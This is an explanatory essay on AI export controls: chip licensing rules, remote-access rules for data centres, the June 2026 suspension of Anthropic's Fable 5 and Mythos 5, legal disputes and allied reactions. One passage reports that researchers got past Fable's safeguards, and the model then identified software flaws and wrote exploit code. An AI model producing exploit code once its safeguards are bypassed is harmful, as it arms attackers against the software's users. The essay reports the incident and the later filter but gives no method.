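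In such a scheme, a European manufacturer gets an order from a trading company in a country that has no sanctions on Russia. The manufacturer may fill in its export papers honestly. The trader then resells the goods, perhaps through a second trader, and the final sale takes place where European customs officers have no authority. Trade statistics sometimes reveal the pattern. The European Union's exports to Kyrgyzstan rose roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2023, far more than Kyrgyz customers could plausibly have needed. But inspectors can't tell from these totals which shipments to search.

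### From shipped chips to rented ones

The United States introduced broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The restrictions depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise nearly as capable. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that measure with one based on a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because traders were sending chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, wherever those companies operate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026).

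The Biden administration went furthest in restricting chip exports in January 2025, with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps on their purchases. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the system to the Allies' rationing in the First World War.

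The framework also required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The exemption for weaker closed models was sensible, because requiring a licence to export one achieves little if anyone can download a better open model.

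The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, though it kept the older chip controls (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). In September 2025 it extended restrictions on blacklisted firms to companies at least half owned by them, but after trade talks with China it suspended the change for a year (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some advanced chips and began judging each application individually (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026).

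On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they still needed licences to sell chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) inferred that American firms might have sold an untold number of chips to such subsidiaries for over a year. FDD is a think tank that favours a hard line on China, and the reminder doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule. But because BIS issued it on a weekend, it probably thought some exporters had misunderstood the rule.

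Chinese companies still rented chips abroad. A company that rents chips never takes delivery of them, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was already a top customer of Google, Oracle and other cloud companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, he estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

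BIS tried to close this gap with a rule released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same requirement applies to companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other embargoed countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

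That many H100s would take about 39 days to complete a training run of 10^24 calculations and more than ten years to complete one of 10^26. A Chinese company that stays under the limit therefore can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but it could run several copies of a frontier model such as Kimi K3.

The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. A company could rent slightly less than the limit from each of ten unconnected data centres and use them all to run models. Training one large model across all ten would be much harder, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly, and BIS would then probably count them as linked.

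BIS depends on chip suppliers to enforce the rule, and they must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that wants more Nvidia chips therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, but one that already has all the chips it needs has much less reason to. A well-designed front company could still deceive either kind of data centre.

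The same rule requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That would help reveal undeclared chips, for example if an operator reported 1,000 chips but its data centre used enough electricity for 10,000.

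### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

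Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its customers had given email addresses but had not shown passports. R Street Institute adds that foreigners can easily disguise where they are connecting from, and that nothing in the order stopped Americans from sending them the model's answers.

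The government acted because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the result a usable cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

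Anthropic disputed this the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and previously known. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, so the results call for some caution. But if they are right, a foreigner who lost access to Fable could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

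The government could reasonably defend a short pause by saying that nobody knew on 12 June how much else the method might unlock. But that argument wouldn't justify a restriction based on nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same method.

On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable's users around the world regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions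 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The order never separated foreigners from Americans. It mainly gave the government leverage over an American company. Congress could have provided that leverage more openly through a licensing law. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licences for frontier models.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

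The Commerce Department had never treated the use of a running model as an export. Under American law, when someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner, the release counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer who works with a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense, but a customer who types a question sees only the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

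The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used to hold, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not in itself an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce authority over remote use. The bill's supporters evidently doubted that the department already had that authority.

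Distillation gives the government a better argument, because someone can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. But the Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program a computer runs, even though a patient expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as help building a cyberweapon, might be controlled technology. That theory supports blocking dangerous answers more than blocking every foreigner.

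Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it worldwide. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule.

The November rule has a firmer legal basis because it requires a licence for the chips, which are physical goods, and uses the licence to influence how a data centre uses them. It also formally repealed the Biden framework, including its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

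### How allies reacted

Allies lost access to Fable along with everyone else. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been cut off, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. At a G7 summit that week, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026).

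Woodward and Rogoyski find no state other than the United States and China that is credibly on the way to independent frontier AI. They recommend that other states pay for enough domestic computing to run licensed or open-weight models for their most sensitive work. They think this would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They also warn that China could stop publishing its best models.

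An American order meant to protect national security could therefore lead more people to use Chinese models that no American company monitors. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the order helped Chinese competitors. It may have, but their low prices were already attracting customers, so it is hard to tell how much difference the order made in three weeks.

### Encryption, machine tools and satellites

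In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from its rivals by controlling its export as a munition. The controls failed largely because researchers published the methods and programmers shared the code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt one American encryption program by scanning its source code from printed books, which were legal to export. An open-weight model is just as hard to contain once people have copies. Encryption is a poor precedent for hosted models, because their users never receive a copy.

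Chip controls are more like those of the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Many of the restricted goods were machines that few countries could make. Even so, one dishonest supplier could do a lot of damage. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, after telling Japanese officials they were simpler models. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

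COCOM's members also had an advantage over today's chip suppliers because they traded little with the Soviet Union, whereas China is one of the largest markets for chips. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is even less suited to controlling chip exports because it includes Russia and makes decisions by consensus.

Satellite navigation is the best precedent for the June order. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards could still deny it to others in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China responded by spending tens of billions of dollars between them on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friendly countries will build their own version of a service if another country can switch it off.

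This comparison probably overstates how many countries will build their own frontier models. A navigation satellite stays useful for years, but a frontier model soon falls behind, and its successor costs more to train. Allies are more likely to keep a capable open model in reserve.

### The San Francisco Declaration

No country makes every part of an advanced chip, so the United States needs other supplier countries to enforce similar limits. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. They promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks the industry depends on, according to VOA (2026).

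Tseng reports that the declaration refers to "hostile actors" without naming China and leaves much of the practical work to working groups. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected, calling AI a shared asset of humanity and opposing ideological dividing lines and exclusive groups. Her objection has some force against rules that keep peaceful users from getting chips, but less against a promise to catch smugglers. China also restricts exports of its own strategic goods.

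A bigger problem is that the signatories don't include Taiwan or the Netherlands, whose companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The November rule, which BIS released within a day of the signing, also requires licences for many chips going to two of the signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. American officials evidently don't yet trust their partners to stop diversion on their own.

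### What a border can stop

| What a foreign user wants | Who can stop it | The usual way round |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making advanced chips | A handful of manufacturers and their governments | Older machines and hidden buyers |
| A large shipment of new chips | The manufacturer, the licensing office and customs | False customers and resale |
| Rented computing power | The data centre, under pressure from its chip supplier | Front companies and small rentals |
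| Use of a hosted model | The provider | False identities, resellers and helpers |
| A closed model's weights | The developer's security staff | Theft |
| A published model's weights | Nobody, after release | None needed |
| Research knowledge | Hardly anyone | Publication and researchers who change jobs |

The R Street Institute says that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is broadly right, though the November rule suggests that a government can also use one to influence a service. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, which is probably true of finished models. But training the next frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to buy, power and hide.

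Chip controls mainly hinder those who need large numbers of chips, so they hardly affect criminals, who can rent a few processors or buy someone else's login. They slow China down, but China has its own chip designers and factories and publishes many of the best open models. They probably restrict countries like Iran and North Korea most, because those countries can't make advanced chips or easily smuggle in enough of them to train a frontier model, though they can still download one.
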